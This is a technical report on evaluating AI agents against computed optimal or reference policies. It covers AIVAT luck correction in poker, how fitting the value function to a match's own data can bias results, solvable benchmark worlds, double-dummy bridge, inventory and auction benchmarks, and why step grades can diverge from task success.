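AIVAT could correct for the cards and for Pluribus's choices, since Pluribus computes a probability for each action with every hand it could be holding. AIVAT couldn't correct for the professionals' choices because nobody knew how likely they were to take each action. For the same reason, the experiment did not establish how the individual professionals ranked.

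The evidence from this match is fairly modest. Brown and Sandholm tested only whether Pluribus was winning and got a p-value of 0.028. A test for a difference in either direction would have given about 0.056, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. A second experiment also suggested that Pluribus was stronger. Two professionals each played 5,000 hands alone against five copies of Pluribus and lost an average of 3.3 big blinds per hundred hands, with a standard error of 1.5.

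In that experiment, Brown and Sandholm also replayed each hand with another copy of Pluribus in the human's seat and subtracted the copy's result from the human's. A copy playing against five identical copies must break even on average, so its result is a control variate that needs no value function. *Baseline* (Davidson, Archibald and Bowling, 2013) had earlier proposed a simple control variate based on self-play, to avoid having to encode expert knowledge carefully, as other methods required.

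The professionals' pay in the first experiment also depended on their luck-corrected results, which used a simpler correction for the cards, and ranged from $0.40 to $1.60 per hand. If the correction were biased, a player who understood it could earn more by exploiting the bias. With an unbiased correction, changing strategy raises a player's average score only if it raises their average winnings.

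### When the value function is fitted to the match

Any value function is guaranteed to give an unbiased estimate as long as it does not depend on how the match turned out. Kim and Sandholm used the 10,000 Pluribus hands to show what happens when it does. They gave every situation that came up, or could have come up, its own adjustable value, then tuned the values to make the corrected results vary as little as possible.

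All 14 players then appeared to win more than 200 big blinds per hundred hands, with standard errors mostly below 7 big blinds. Nobody wins at anything like that rate, and they can't all have won, because in poker one player's gain is another's loss.

Kim and Sandholm next tuned the values to make a chosen player look as good or as bad as possible. For each of the 14 players, one set of values made the player appear to have won and another made the same player appear to have lost, with every p-value below 10⁻⁶².

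The one-draw game shows how this can happen. Suppose a player gets six good draws and four bad ones in ten games, and wins six. The uncorrected average is 0.2. With the true values, luck adds up to 6 × 0.6 − 4 × 0.6 = 1.2, or 0.12 per game, so the corrected average is 0.08. But an evaluator who has seen the draws could value a good one at −10 and a bad one at 10. Luck is then −2 per game and the corrected average is 2.2, although nobody can win more than 1 per game. Swapping the two values gives a corrected average of −1.8.

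An evaluator who can adjust thousands of values can move the average and shrink the standard error at the same time. With only two values to adjust, the corrected results would also vary widely, and readers could detect the trick from the large standard error.

To prevent this, Kim and Sandholm propose finalizing the value function before seeing the evaluation data. They know of no published use of AIVAT that broke this rule, and they say the original Pluribus results were correct. White and Bowling also met it by using separate hands for training and testing. An evaluator who tried several ready-made value functions and reported the most favorable result would break the rule, even without fitting anything.

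Kim and Sandholm also propose giving less weight to hands where the value function is less certain. With MIVAT on the Pluribus data, this weighting reduced the standard error from 9.9 to 7.5 big blinds per hundred hands, which they equate to needing 43% fewer hands. The 9.9 comes from their own estimator with all hands weighted equally, which was noisier than the uncorrected results. Compared with the uncorrected standard error of 8.8, the weighted estimator needs about 27% fewer hands.

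Unequal weights can also bias the result. For example, if the value function is less certain about hands that the agent tends to win, those hands will count for too little. Kim and Sandholm estimated the bias at 0.3 big blinds per hundred hands for their main model, but at 8.0 for two others, which is more than those models' standard errors of 7.4. An evaluator using this weighting should therefore also report the estimated bias and the equally weighted result.

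### What an agent test would need

To use these corrections on an AI agent, an evaluator needs the true probabilities of at least some random events and a value function fixed in advance. The function doesn't have to come from a solver. Success rates from earlier agents would do, for example, if the evaluator draws tasks at random from a fixed pool. Suppose that half the tasks in the pool have been solved 80% of the time and the other half 20%. An agent that happens to draw more of the easy tasks gets a lower corrected score, just as a player does after good draws in the one-draw game. If the new agent finds the same tasks easy and hard, the correction removes 36% of the variance. (An evaluator who can choose the tasks could get much the same benefit by assigning equal numbers of each kind.)

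An evaluator can also correct for luck during a task. White and Bowling suggest treating each call to a random number generator in a complex simulator as a chance event, and name robot soccer and a trading competition as candidates. In a simulated business, the evaluator could record each random change in demand and compare the estimated value of the resulting situation with the average estimated value over the changes that could have occurred.

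The agent's own random choices are harder to correct for, because the evaluator needs a probability and a value for every action the agent might have taken. If another player's strategy is known, the evaluator can correct for that player's choices instead. The evaluator can therefore use AIVAT in matches like those in the GTO Wizard Benchmark, where it controls the opposing program, even if the language model's action probabilities are unknown.

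Wrong probabilities are worse than wrong values. If 60% of draws in the one-draw game are good, the player's true average is 0.12. An evaluator who assumes that the draw is fair and uses values of 0.6 and −0.6 will subtract 0.12 too much and report an average of 0, however many games the player completes. A test on the live internet or with real customers involves a lot of luck, but the evaluator rarely knows the odds and so can't safely subtract it.

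## Can agent tasks be built so that the best choice is computable?

An evaluator can make the best choice computable by inventing a small world for the task. The evaluator then knows the world's rules and probabilities, so a solver can calculate the value of every choice, even when the agent is a language model reading a story. Some existing puzzles are also small enough to solve, such as FrozenLake, where an agent crosses slippery ice (results appear under "Why can an agent choose worse-graded steps and succeed more often?"). The evaluator still has to decide what information the reference policy may use, and that decision can reverse a grade. Good scores on solvable tasks are only weak evidence about how an agent will do on tasks that have no solver.

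### Sixty worlds in which looking can hurt

Each of the 60 worlds in *Seen Is Set in Stone* is a short story about an agent who can travel back in time once. In one, a dance troupe can perform only if its golden dragon head went on the van on Saturday and the troupe goes to the right parade gate. There is a 30% chance that the head went on the van, and the right gate is equally likely to be east or west. The agent can go back, load the head and tell the troupe which gate to use. Before traveling, it can look at a notice that names the gate, a photo of the hall taken after the van left, and a description of the parade route, which doesn't help.

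Under the "info" rule, reading a record only gives the agent information. Under the "lock" rule, whatever the agent has read also stays true after it travels back, so if the photo shows the head still on its stand, the agent can no longer load the head.

The solver uses *expectimax*, a backward calculation like the one for blackjack, with unread records in place of undealt cards. For the first action under the lock rule, it gives:

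| First action | What happens next | Chance of success | Decision loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the notice | The agent learns the gate, then loads the head | 100% | 0 |
| Travel at once | The agent loads the head but has to guess the gate | 50% | 0.5 |
| Read the photo | The plan works only if the head was already on the van | 30% | 0.7 |

A single decision-maker can normally ignore free information, so having it does no harm. The lock rule removes that guarantee, and half of the worlds contain a trap record like the photo. An agent could avoid every trap by reading nothing, so the other 30 worlds contain a record worth reading. In 15 of these, that record locks a fact, but the benefit of the information outweighs the harm from the lock. Across the trap worlds, the best policy under the lock rule succeeds 90% of the time, compared with 66% for never reading and 41% for reading the trap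 first.

Five models played each trap world 12 times under each rule:

| Model | Read the trap, info rule | Read the trap, lock rule | Succeeded, lock rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 36% | 4% | 89% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 43% | 28% | 82% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 48% | 39% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 41% | 56% | 67% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 79% | 72% | 45% |
| Best policy | – | 0% | 91% |

The step grades show that Haiku, Luna and Sonnet lost almost nothing under the info rule. Under the lock rule, at least 97% of their losses came from reading records rather than from what they did when they traveled. They seemed to understand the lock rule. After a trap had locked a change they needed, Haiku tried to make the change 5% of the time and Luna 2%. Sonnet tried 39% of the time, but almost always wrote that the change would fail.

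These models failed to apply the rule before reading. In one world, Haiku calculated that traveling at once gave a 60% chance of success. It also noted that the task would be impossible if a certain photo showed the wrong thing. But it read the photo first, without calculating that doing so would cut the chance to 30%.

Adding a sentence to the rule saying that reading a record can make some changes impossible cut these three models' trap reads by a third to a half. Putting the same reminder under every record cut the rate of trap reads to 3% for Haiku, 6% for Luna and 1% for Sonnet. Notes that named the locked fact worked no better, and none of these additions helped GPT-4o-mini.

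The exact rates depend on the wording. A paraphrase of the lock rule raised Sonnet's trap reads by 21 percentage points, although every model still fell for some traps. The grades also assume that the story gives the agent all the information the solver uses. To check this, fresh copies of Claude Opus 5.5, which had drafted the worlds, solved them from the text alone. All 420 solutions matched the solver's, but no humans have done the same check yet.

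### Starting from the answer

A solver can list every situation only when the task is small. With *converse optimality*, a designer avoids this limit by first choosing the value of each situation and the best policy, then building a task that fits them. *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality* (Ouerdane, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to create control tasks with robot arms, vehicles and simulated quadrotors.

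Suppose a designer wants the cheapest route to the finish to cost 10 from point A and 6 from point B. The step from A to B must then cost 10 − 6 = 4, and the step from B to the finish must cost 6. The designer can add a direct route from A to the finish that costs 10 or more. If it costs 12, taking it is a mistake because it costs 2 more than the cheapest route.

For a task with chance events, the designer checks this quantity for every situation s and action a:

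c(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] − V(s)

Here c is the cost of the action, γ is the weight on later steps, V is the chosen value (the expected total cost from a situation onward), and E[V(s′)] is its average over the situations that could come next. If the quantity is zero for every action the chosen policy takes and nonnegative for every other action, the policy is optimal. The quantity then also equals the decision loss, measured in costs, so the evaluator can grade any action without running a solver. The learning program has no access to the answer during training.

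The method needs a formula for what every action does. Ouerdane and colleagues can write one for a robot arm, whose state is a list of numbers. To build a software project this way, a designer would need a formula for how each possible edit changes the rest of the project.

### What may the reference know?

Suppose a prize worth 1 is in one of two boxes, with equal chances. The agent can open a box at once, or look first, for a penalty of 0.1, and then open the right one. Based on what the agent knows, looking is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 and guessing is worth 0.5. A clairvoyant reference is computed using the prize's location, so it assigns 1 to opening that box and 0 to opening the other.

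| What the agent does | Loss against the clairvoyant reference | Loss against the information-limited reference |
|---|---|---|
| Looks first | 0.1 | 0 |
| Guesses and finds the prize | 0 | 0.4 |
| Guesses and finds nothing | 1 | 0.4 |

The clairvoyant reference marks the sensible choice as a mistake and gives the lucky guess a perfect grade. Over many games, it still ranks the two policies correctly, because guessing loses 0.5 on average and looking loses 0.1. But both averages are 0.1 too high, a kind of gap that Ouerdane and colleagues call an *information penalty*. Even a perfect agent would lose 0.1 on average, so the clairvoyant figure overstates how much an agent could improve.

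The actions the reference may take also matter. *Verify Claims, Not Scores* (2026) defines a separate best score for each combination of information and permitted actions. If the agent may open only the left box, knowing where the prize is adds nothing, because it gets 0.5 on average either way. If it may open either box, the same knowledge adds 0.5. An evaluator who tested only the first version would wrongly conclude that the information was worthless.

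Averaging a clairvoyant reference's values over everything the agent considers possible does not fix the reference. Suppose we add a third option, waiting, which loses 0.05 and reveals nothing. Wherever the prize is, a clairvoyant player who waits will then open the right box and end up with 0.95. Waiting therefore averages 0.95 and appears better than looking, which averages 0.9. But an agent that waits still doesn't know where the prize is, so the best it can do next is look, which leaves it with 0.85.

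### Double-dummy bridge

Bridge programs have made this mistake for decades. In bridge, four players in two partnerships hold 13 cards each. One player, the declarer, plays their own hand and their partner's, which lies face up. The declarer tries to win a promised number of *tricks* (rounds in which each hand plays one card) but can't see the defenders' cards. *Double-dummy analysis* finds the best result for each side when all four hands are visible. An article from the American Contract Bridge League compares this to getting a printout of the deal and hours to study it before playing.

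*GIB* (Ginsberg, 2011) describes a bridge program that could solve a full deal double dummy in about a second. To choose a card, early versions of the program repeatedly dealt the hidden cards at random, consistent with the bidding and play so far. They solved each deal double dummy and played the card with the best average result.

Ginsberg gives an example in which the declarer's success depends on which defender holds a certain queen, with equal chances:

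| Line of play | Average double-dummy value | Actual chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| A: play West for the queen | 50% | 50% |
| B: play East for the queen | 50% | 50% |
| C: put off the guess | 100% | 50% |
| D: a line that works either way | 100% | 100% |

Line C is like waiting in the box game. The analysis solves each sampled deal with the queen's location known, so the later guess is always right. The program therefore rates C as highly as D and picks between them at random. It also assigns no value to playing a card just to find out where the queen is.

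*Search in Games with Incomplete Information* (Frank and Basin, 1996) studies these problems in bridge. The error in line C is now called *strategy fusion*, because the calculation combines plays that suit different deals, as if the declarer could tell the deals apart. A second problem, *non-locality*, is that the value of a position can depend on choices in other parts of the game. For example, the value of a poker call depends on which other hands the opponent would have bet.

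*Finding Optimal Strategies for Imperfect Information Games* (Frank, Basin and Matsubara, 1998) tested the sampling method and a new method that addressed these errors on a large set of bridge problems. Sampling solved 66% of them, and the new method solved over 95%. The new method also exposed five mistakes in the expert textbook that supplied the answers. Two decades later, the best bridge programs still used sampling, according to *The αμ Search Algorithm for the Game of Bridge* (Cazenave and Ventos, 2019), which proposed a search that removes strategy fusion if it has enough time.

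Sampling remained in use partly because double-dummy results are close to real ones on average. Richard Pavlicek compared 79,942 contracts from top-level matches with their double-dummy results. The declarers won 9.28 tricks on average, against 9.21 double dummy. The real declarers did slightly better because double-dummy defenders, who can see every hand, always lead the best card, while real defenders sometimes don't. When Pavlicek started the analysis after the card actually led, the double-dummy average rose to 9.44.

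These averages are weak evidence about single plays, because the two sides' mistakes largely cancel. Ginsberg also used double-dummy analysis to count mistakes by expert declarers, and points out that such a count gives no credit for setting the defenders a difficult problem. If a declarer fails to look for the queen, the count records a mistake only when a later guess goes wrong.

### A reference that sees what the agent sees

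*STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) is a longer task whose reference has no access to the hidden state. The agent orders stock for an electronics importer for 26 weeks. Sea freight normally costs $4 per unit and takes three weeks, air freight costs $15 and arrives the next week, and each missed sale costs $20. Six hidden factors affect these costs: demand, the supplier's condition, the freight market, port congestion, product quality and the state of a canal. The agent sees only symptoms, such as waiting times at the port, and has to explain its reasoning with each weekly order.

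The six factors change independently, and nothing the agent does affects them. A program can therefore keep exact probabilities for each factor separately and update them by Bayes' rule. For example, when the canal is on alert, it has a 50% chance of closing the next week and a 20% chance of a false alarm. Both make the count of passing ships collapse in the same way. After a collapse, the probability of a real closure is

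0.5 / (0.5 + 0.2) = 71%

The agent sees the same collapse but doesn't know the 50% and 20% figures, because its instructions describe the factors only in words. This remaining advantage over the agent, which Deb and Krishnan disclose, applies to all six factors.

Each week, the reference policy draws about 200 possible futures from its current probabilities, tries a short list of actions in each, and takes the cheapest. Deb and Krishnan also run a simple rule that orders up to a fixed stock level and ignores every symptom. They place the agent between the two:

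skill = (cost of simple rule − cost of agent) / (cost of simple rule − cost of reference)

In one run, the simple rule cost $9,101, the reference $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539, so Sonnet's skill was 562 / 2,169 = 0.26. Over 50 sequences of events, the results were:

| Model | Hidden problems it named | Average skill | Sequences where it beat the simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 | 42 |
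| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 | 40 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 | 21 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 | 28 |

The models detected problems about equally often, usually in the week they began, but their costs differed greatly. In one run, Sonnet correctly identified congestion at the port but still relied on 104 units in transit, many of them stuck behind that congestion, and ordered nothing while its shelves were empty. DeepSeek overreacted to a two-week canal closure by ordering 80 units when 117 were already on the way and customers were buying about 20 a week.

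Deb and Krishnan conclude that the models' failures are mostly in acting, not in working out what is happening. The two runs above fit that conclusion, but the skill scores don't establish it. A model can identify port congestion without having information about how long it usually lasts, while the reference uses the exact probability that it will continue. Some of the shortfall may come from that difference.

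*TERMS-Bench* (2026), a negotiation task, separates the two kinds of failure more directly. Its evaluator can calculate exact probabilities for the other side's hidden type and give the model a summary of them, leaving everything else unchanged. If the model then gets better deals, its own beliefs about the other side had been leading to worse ones.

An evaluator could instead remove the reference's advantage by computing the reference without the true parameters. *Large Language Models for Sequential Decision-Making* (Zhang, Aghaei and Saghafian, 2026) describes decision problems in which the true probabilities are unknown and the planner has only a set of plausible models. The planner values each action by a weighted average of its worst and best results across those models, with weight α on the worst. If the reference were built this way, its grades would depend on the evaluator's choice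 of α and of the plausible models.

### Why agents sometimes beat the reference

Agents in STOCKTAKE beat the reference (a score above 1) in 33 of 196 runs, partly because of luck. An agent that treats every collapse in canal traffic as a false alarm is making a poor bet, but it will be right 29% of the time.

The reference is also not the best possible policy. It considers only three order sizes at a time and assumes that a simple ordering rule will make all later decisions. It never pays $30 for a briefing that reveals the true state of the canal, which agents are allowed to do. An agent could therefore score above 1 by making better decisions, but a single score doesn't show whether better decisions were the reason.

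*Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) addresses the same problem by reporting results for two reference planners. One has correct models of the task but plans only approximately, and agents sometimes beat it. The other has access to the true state and plans exactly, so no agent with a limited view can do better on average. The best average score such an agent could reach lies between the two planners' average scores.

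### A ceiling that moves with the agent

*Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (Ahmed, Cai and colleagues, 2026) presents an auction benchmark whose reference has full hindsight. The agent competes against three rule-based sellers, selling to 24 simulated customers over about 79 rounds and choosing a product and a price for each. It can't see what the customers value or what its rivals are about to offer, but the reference uses both.

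Suppose a customer values a product at $100, it costs the agent $80 to make, and the best rival offer would leave the customer $12 better off. The agent can win the sale at any price below $88, so the reference profit is $8. If the agent charges $84, it wins the sale but earns $4 less than the reference because it underpriced. If it charges $90, it loses the sale and the whole $8.

The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting, earned 32% of the hindsight profit. Some of the gap is unavoidable, because any agent would have to spend some rounds learning what customers want, and half the customers' preferences change without warning halfway through the game.

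The hindsight profit also depends on how the agent plays. Rivals raise their prices after winning a customer and cut them after losing one, so an agent that wins often has less profit available to it. Adding each agent's losses to its earnings gives a hindsight profit of about $9,400 for Opus 4.6 with extended thinking off, $8,440 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and about $11,000 for GPT-5.4 with no reasoning, which earned only $266.

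How the ceiling is calculated can change the ranking. Opus earned more than Gemini ($2,769 against $2,614), but Gemini earned a larger share of its own ceiling (31.0% against 29.5%). When Ahmed and colleagues recalculated the ceiling using the typical rival offers across all models, Opus had the larger share (29.3% against 27.6%).

Even this corrected reference treats each auction separately. An agent might earn more over the whole game by letting a rival win now and charging more after the rival has raised its price. The reference would count the lost sale as a mistake.

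### From a computed optimum to the best known policy

As a problem grows, an evaluator may have to compare agents with the best known policy instead of the exact optimum. In *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms*, Baek (2026) used both kinds of benchmark to test language models on operations research (OR) problems, such as how much stock to order. The models wrote ordering policies as code instead of making each decision themselves, so Baek graded whole policies rather than single steps.

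In one problem, a store places an order every period and loses any sale it can't fill. Deliveries take a fixed number of periods, so an exact solver has to track every order still on its way. With average demand of 5 units, an order can be any size from 0 to 15, so each extra period of delay multiplies the number of possible combinations by 16. Baek computed the exact optimum for delays of two to four periods. For longer or random delays, Baek tuned several published rules to each case and used the one with the lowest cost as the reference.

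Here is how the models did when each wrote one program for all fixed delays and another for random delays:

| Model | Six solvable cases: cost above the optimum | Twenty larger cases, against the best published rule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | At most 0.14% | Cheaper in all 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | At most 0.07% | Cheaper or within 0.5% in 17 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.7% to 3.3% | Never cheaper |
| GPT-5.1 | 30% to 79% | Worse |

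The weaker models did worse on both kinds of case, so poor results on the solvable cases were a useful warning. The solvable cases were less useful for comparing strong models. When the models could write a separate policy for each case, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6-Sol were both within 0.07% of the optimum on all the solvable ones. But GPT-5.6-Sol beat the best published rule at every fixed delay from five to ten periods, while GPT-5.4 only matched that rule at several of them.

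The solvable cases and the larger ones probably test different skills. The models could run code, and the largest solvable case takes about ten seconds to solve exactly. A model could get a perfect score on these cases by recognizing that they were solvable and running the standard calculation. In the larger cases, it had to come up with a good rule of its own.

In solvable cases, a score of zero means that the policy is optimal, but in larger cases it means only that the policy is as good as the best one known. On two problems with a warehouse supplying several stores, GPT-5.6-Sol's policies cost 22.8% less than the reference on average. The reference was therefore far from optimal, but this result doesn't show how close GPT-5.6-Sol's policies were to optimal.

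A solver that runs out of time before proving which plan is best can sometimes still bound how much worse an agent's plan is. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026), which tests what agents choose to ask people, reports this loss as a range when it has no proven optimum. For example, if the solver's best plan costs $100 and it has proved that no plan costs less than $96, an agent's $103 plan costs between $3 and $7 more than the best possible plan.

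Another option is to solve a simplified version of the task. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) grades conversations in which a model may ask clarifying questions. It compares the model with a planner that chooses among a limited set of abstract moves, so the loss measures distance from that planner rather than from the best possible conversation. "Which requirements of a solver do open-ended tasks fail to meet?" covers tasks with free-form actions.

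### Do results on solvable tasks predict anything else?

Baek's solvable and larger cases come from the same family of fully specified problems, so they are a mild test of whether results carry over. Rankings can change even within one task. In STOCKTAKE, Claude Sonnet 5 had higher average skill than GPT-5.4 on sequences with long-lasting disruptions (0.70 against 0.55), but much lower skill when several disruptions overlapped (0.33 against 0.86). Each model played each sequence only once, so some of this variation may be noise.

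A stronger model can also do worse on a particular solvable task. In *Seen Is Set in Stone*, Sonnet 5.5 read the trap twice as often as Haiku 5.5, a smaller model from the same family. An evaluator who used only the paper's worlds to choose between the two for ordinary office work might well pick the wrong one.

None of these studies compares agents' losses on solvable tasks with their success at real work. A study that did would need to grade a few dozen agents of varying ability on both. It should also check whether the solvable tasks predict real success better than an ordinary benchmark score does, since stronger models tend to do better on most tests.

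## Why can an agent choose worse-graded steps and succeed more often?

Step grades and results can disagree even when every grade is exact. A grade may assume perfect later play that the agent can't manage, or come from situations the agent rarely reaches. An average grade over many steps can also hide the few errors that decide the outcome. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports such a disagreement in language models after *reinforcement learning*, in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for finishing them.

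### Worse steps, more finished tasks

Zhu and colleagues tested a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on two tasks before and after this training. The first was FrozenLake, a puzzle about crossing ice. In their version the ice isn't slippery, so every move goes where the agent intends, and a program can calculate the exact value of each action given the turns left. In the second, DeepCoder-MT, the agent writes a program, sees which automatic tests it fails, and revises it over up to ten turns. Exact values aren't available for this task, so the researchers graded each program by the share of tests it passed.

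They took equal numbers of situations from each model's attempts, drew 16 actions from each model in every situation, and compared the average grades. The trained model did better in only 42.8% of the FrozenLake situations and 46.8% of the coding ones, and its overall average was no higher than the base model's. The coding figure is close to an even split, but on a fixed set of 512 coding situations, the average step grade fell by 0.097 during training while the reward for whole attempts rose by 0.331.

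The trained model still finished more tasks when it had enough turns. Here is how often at least one of eight attempts succeeded, including results for BFCL, which tests calls to software tools, and InterCode-SQL, which tests database queries:

| Task (full turn limit) | Base, quarter of turns | Trained, quarter of turns | Base, all turns | Trained, all turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake (70) | 30.3% | 28.7% | 61.6% | 72.4% |
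| DeepCoder-MT (10) | 34.0% | 29.2% | 48.3% | 59.0% |
| BFCL (24) | 3.0% | 2.5% | 26.4% | 30.2% |
| InterCode-SQL (10) | 23.1% | 23.1% | 33.5% | 46.0% |

With a quarter of the turns, the advantage disappeared or reversed. Some FrozenLake and BFCL tasks are impossible in so few turns. But a perfect programmer could solve every coding task in one turn, so impossible tasks don't explain the reversal in coding.

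Zhu and colleagues then tested how the models recover from errors. On FrozenLake they inserted a random move that took the agent farther from the goal, and on the coding task they had a smaller model damage the program. After these errors, the trained model chose better than the base model in 65.7% of FrozenLake cases and 67.3% of coding cases. It also finished more often, at 51.3% versus 38.6% on FrozenLake and 38.5% versus 22.9% on coding. On BFCL, both models faced the same 191 failed tool calls. The trained model corrected 79 at its next step, and the base model corrected 52. The researchers describe the inserted errors as proxies, and an agent's own errors may be harder for it to notice.

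The trained model's choices were also worse than the base model's early in an attempt and better later. The study therefore tested when the advantage appears, but not why the step grades did not reflect it. It did not regrade each action using the model's own later play, or add up the losses along each model's path. The explanations below are inferences from how such grades work, with support from other studies.

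One possible explanation, which applies only to FrozenLake, is that detours lower an agent's grades but don't lower its success rate unless it runs out of turns. The exact values shrink by 5% for every extra turn. A step in the wrong direction adds two moves compared with a step in the right one, so it is worth 0.95² ≈ 90% as much. This explanation fits the results in the table, but Zhu and colleagues did not test it.

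### Perfect follow-up and the agent's own

Exact values of this kind assume that the agent plays perfectly after the graded step. Suppose it has to choose between two routes:

| Route | Success with perfect follow-up | Success with the agent's own follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 40% |
| B | 80% | 75% |

Route B's chance of success is 15 percentage points lower than route A's if the agent plays optimally afterwards, but 35 points higher if the agent continues with its own policy. A solver therefore gives B the worse grade, even though the agent succeeds almost twice as often by choosing it. Walter Browne's queen against rook was like route A, in that perfect play was certain to win, but he failed to win at his first attempt. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) finds that the moves needed to justify an engine's evaluation are often beyond most human players.

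The optimal standard still ranks the two agents correctly if the evaluator adds up the losses at every step on each agent's own path. The agent that takes A loses nothing at the fork but 55 points afterwards. The agent that takes B loses 15 points at the fork and 5 afterwards, for a total of 20. By the performance difference lemma, these totals equal each agent's shortfall from 95%. So assuming perfect follow-up can make a single grade misleading, but it can't by itself reverse a ranking based on total losses.

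*Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) tested how weak follow-up moves affect results in chess. Each side had a strong program and a weak one, and a coin toss before every move decided which played. The weak program on both sides was Maia 1100, which imitates human amateurs. One side's strong program was the superhuman engine Leela. The other side's strong program looked two plies ahead and averaged over which program might move next.

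This second program gave up 1.37 percentage points of winning chance per move, compared with Leela's 1.16. But its team scored 66.5% against Leela's team. Playing alone against Leela in ordinary chess, it scored only 14%.

Maia lost 3.37 points per move as this program's partner and 4.21 as Leela's. Averaged over both members of each team, the winning team lost about 2.4 points per move and Leela's team about 2.7, so the average grade across all of a team's moves ranks the teams correctly. Part of the gain came from making positions difficult for the opposing Maia, so the experiment doesn't isolate the benefit of leaving one's own partner positions it can handle.

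The benefit also depended on predicting the weak partner well. Programs designed around Maia lost when Hamade and colleagues replaced it with a weakened Stockfish of similar strength but different style. For the same reason, an evaluator who scores actions by how well the agent itself follows them up has to measure those scores again whenever the agent changes.

### Situations the agent seldom reaches

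Grading two agents on a shared set of situations gives a fair comparison of their choices there, because neither gets easier positions. But the results depend on the situations each agent actually reaches. In this made-up example, perfect play always succeeds and every attempt has ten steps:

| | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss in ordinary situations | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Average loss after an error | 0.06 | 0.05 |
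| Share of its own steps that follow an error | 50% | 10% |
| Average loss on the shared set | 0.032 | 0.036 |
| Average loss on its own steps | 0.040 | 0.032 |
| Success rate | 60% | 68% |

The shared set takes half its situations from each model, so 30% of them follow an error. The trained model does worse on this set, but it recovers quickly from errors and spends most of its time in ordinary situations. The base model gets stuck in the situations that follow errors, where its choices do more harm. Zhu and colleagues found the same general pattern but didn't report how often each model was in those situations or how much harm its choices did there, so the size of this effect is unknown.

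The problem is well known to researchers who test agents on recorded tasks. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, found that two self-driving models with identical prediction errors on recorded data could drive very differently. *GUI-Libra* (2026), which trains agents to operate apps and websites, gives a bound on how far such tests can mislead:

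success rate ≥ 1 − H × C × (1 − M − η)

H is the maximum number of steps, M is how often the agent chooses the recorded action, and η is how often it chooses a different action that is also valid. C measures how far the agent strays from the recorded situations. It is the largest ratio, over all situations and steps, of how often the agent reaches a situation at that step to how often that situation appears in the recordings.

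If 98% of an agent's choices on the recorded screens are valid and tasks take up to ten steps, the bound guarantees 80% success when C is 1, 40% when C is 3, and nothing when C is 5. The bound also requires the recordings to include every situation the agent can reach, which is unlikely once the agent makes unusual mistakes.

*Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares six models' step accuracy on recorded phone screens with their success in AndroidWorld, where they operate apps themselves. Step accuracy explained about half of the variation in success, though six models are too few for a precise estimate. One model completed 52% of tasks and another completed 13%, even though the first had slightly lower step accuracy (54.5% against 56.7%). The accuracy score marks valid alternatives to the recorded action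 as wrong.

The prediction improved when Qu and colleagues included a model's own earlier reasoning in the history wherever the model had chosen the recorded action, which made the test more like actual use. *OpenCUA* (2025) found a strong relationship between step accuracy and success on computer tasks with a limit of 15 steps. Its test accepted several reasonable actions at each step, and a short limit leaves fewer steps to recover from errors.

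### Averages over steps

The 42.8% figure for FrozenLake counts small and large differences equally. An agent could lose 0.01 more than another agent in each of 57 situations out of 100, but 0.10 less in each of the other 43. It would win fewer comparisons and still have a much lower average loss. This can't be the whole explanation for Zhu and colleagues' results, because the trained model's average grade was no better.

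An agent's average grade can miss errors that are rare but fatal. If an agent makes one fatal error every 500 steps on average, it ruins nearly 10% of attempts that last 50 steps. But a random sample of 200 graded steps has a 67% chance of containing no such error. The agent's average grade would then look excellent, and a slightly less precise agent that never makes fatal errors would look worse.

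Dividing by the number of steps can also reward an agent for giving up. An agent that gets three of four steps right and then stops scores 75%, while one that gets eight of twelve right and finishes the task scores 67%. Early stopping inflated the weakest model's share of correct steps in *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026; see "Can people or models grade each step reliably?"). Early stopping is less likely to explain Zhu and colleagues' result, because they compared the two models in the same situations.

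An evaluator with exact values can avoid this by treating stopping as a decision. If perfect play would still have succeeded 80% of the time, giving up has a decision loss of 0.8. The evaluator should add up the losses over each attempt, then average those totals across attempts. Reporting the largest losses separately also helps, especially for actions that can't be undone.

### The cost of thinking

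A solver's grade usually ignores how long the agent took to choose. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, point out that a chess program could choose the right move but take 10⁵⁰ times too long. Such a program would lose on time even if every move it chose was right.

They propose judging an agent by *bounded optimality* instead. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that can run on the same machine would do better in the same environment, once the time it takes is counted. If each second lowers the value of the result by c, a method that takes t seconds to find an action worth q is worth q − ct overall. Suppose c is 0.005. A quick method that finds an action worth 0.80 in one second is then worth 0.795, while a slow one that finds an action worth 0.90 in 30 seconds is worth 0.75. A grade based only on the actions would still give the quick method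 a loss of 0.10.

An uncertain deadline can have the same effect. In one of Russell and Subramanian's examples, one method takes five seconds to find an action worth 0.5, and another takes seven seconds to find one worth 0.7. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any time in the next ten seconds, and an agent with no answer by then gets nothing. Used alone, the faster method has a 0.5 chance of finishing in time, so it is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The slower one has a 0.3 chance, so it is worth 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21.

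Bounded optimality is hard to use for grading single steps because it applies to the whole program. A rule that makes a poor choice in one situation may save enough time elsewhere to be worth keeping. Finding the best program is also usually impractical. Russell and Subramanian could find it for simple sets of decision methods, but not for chess on a personal computer. An evaluator can instead compare agents under the same limits on time and computation, and include any extra resource use in the final score.

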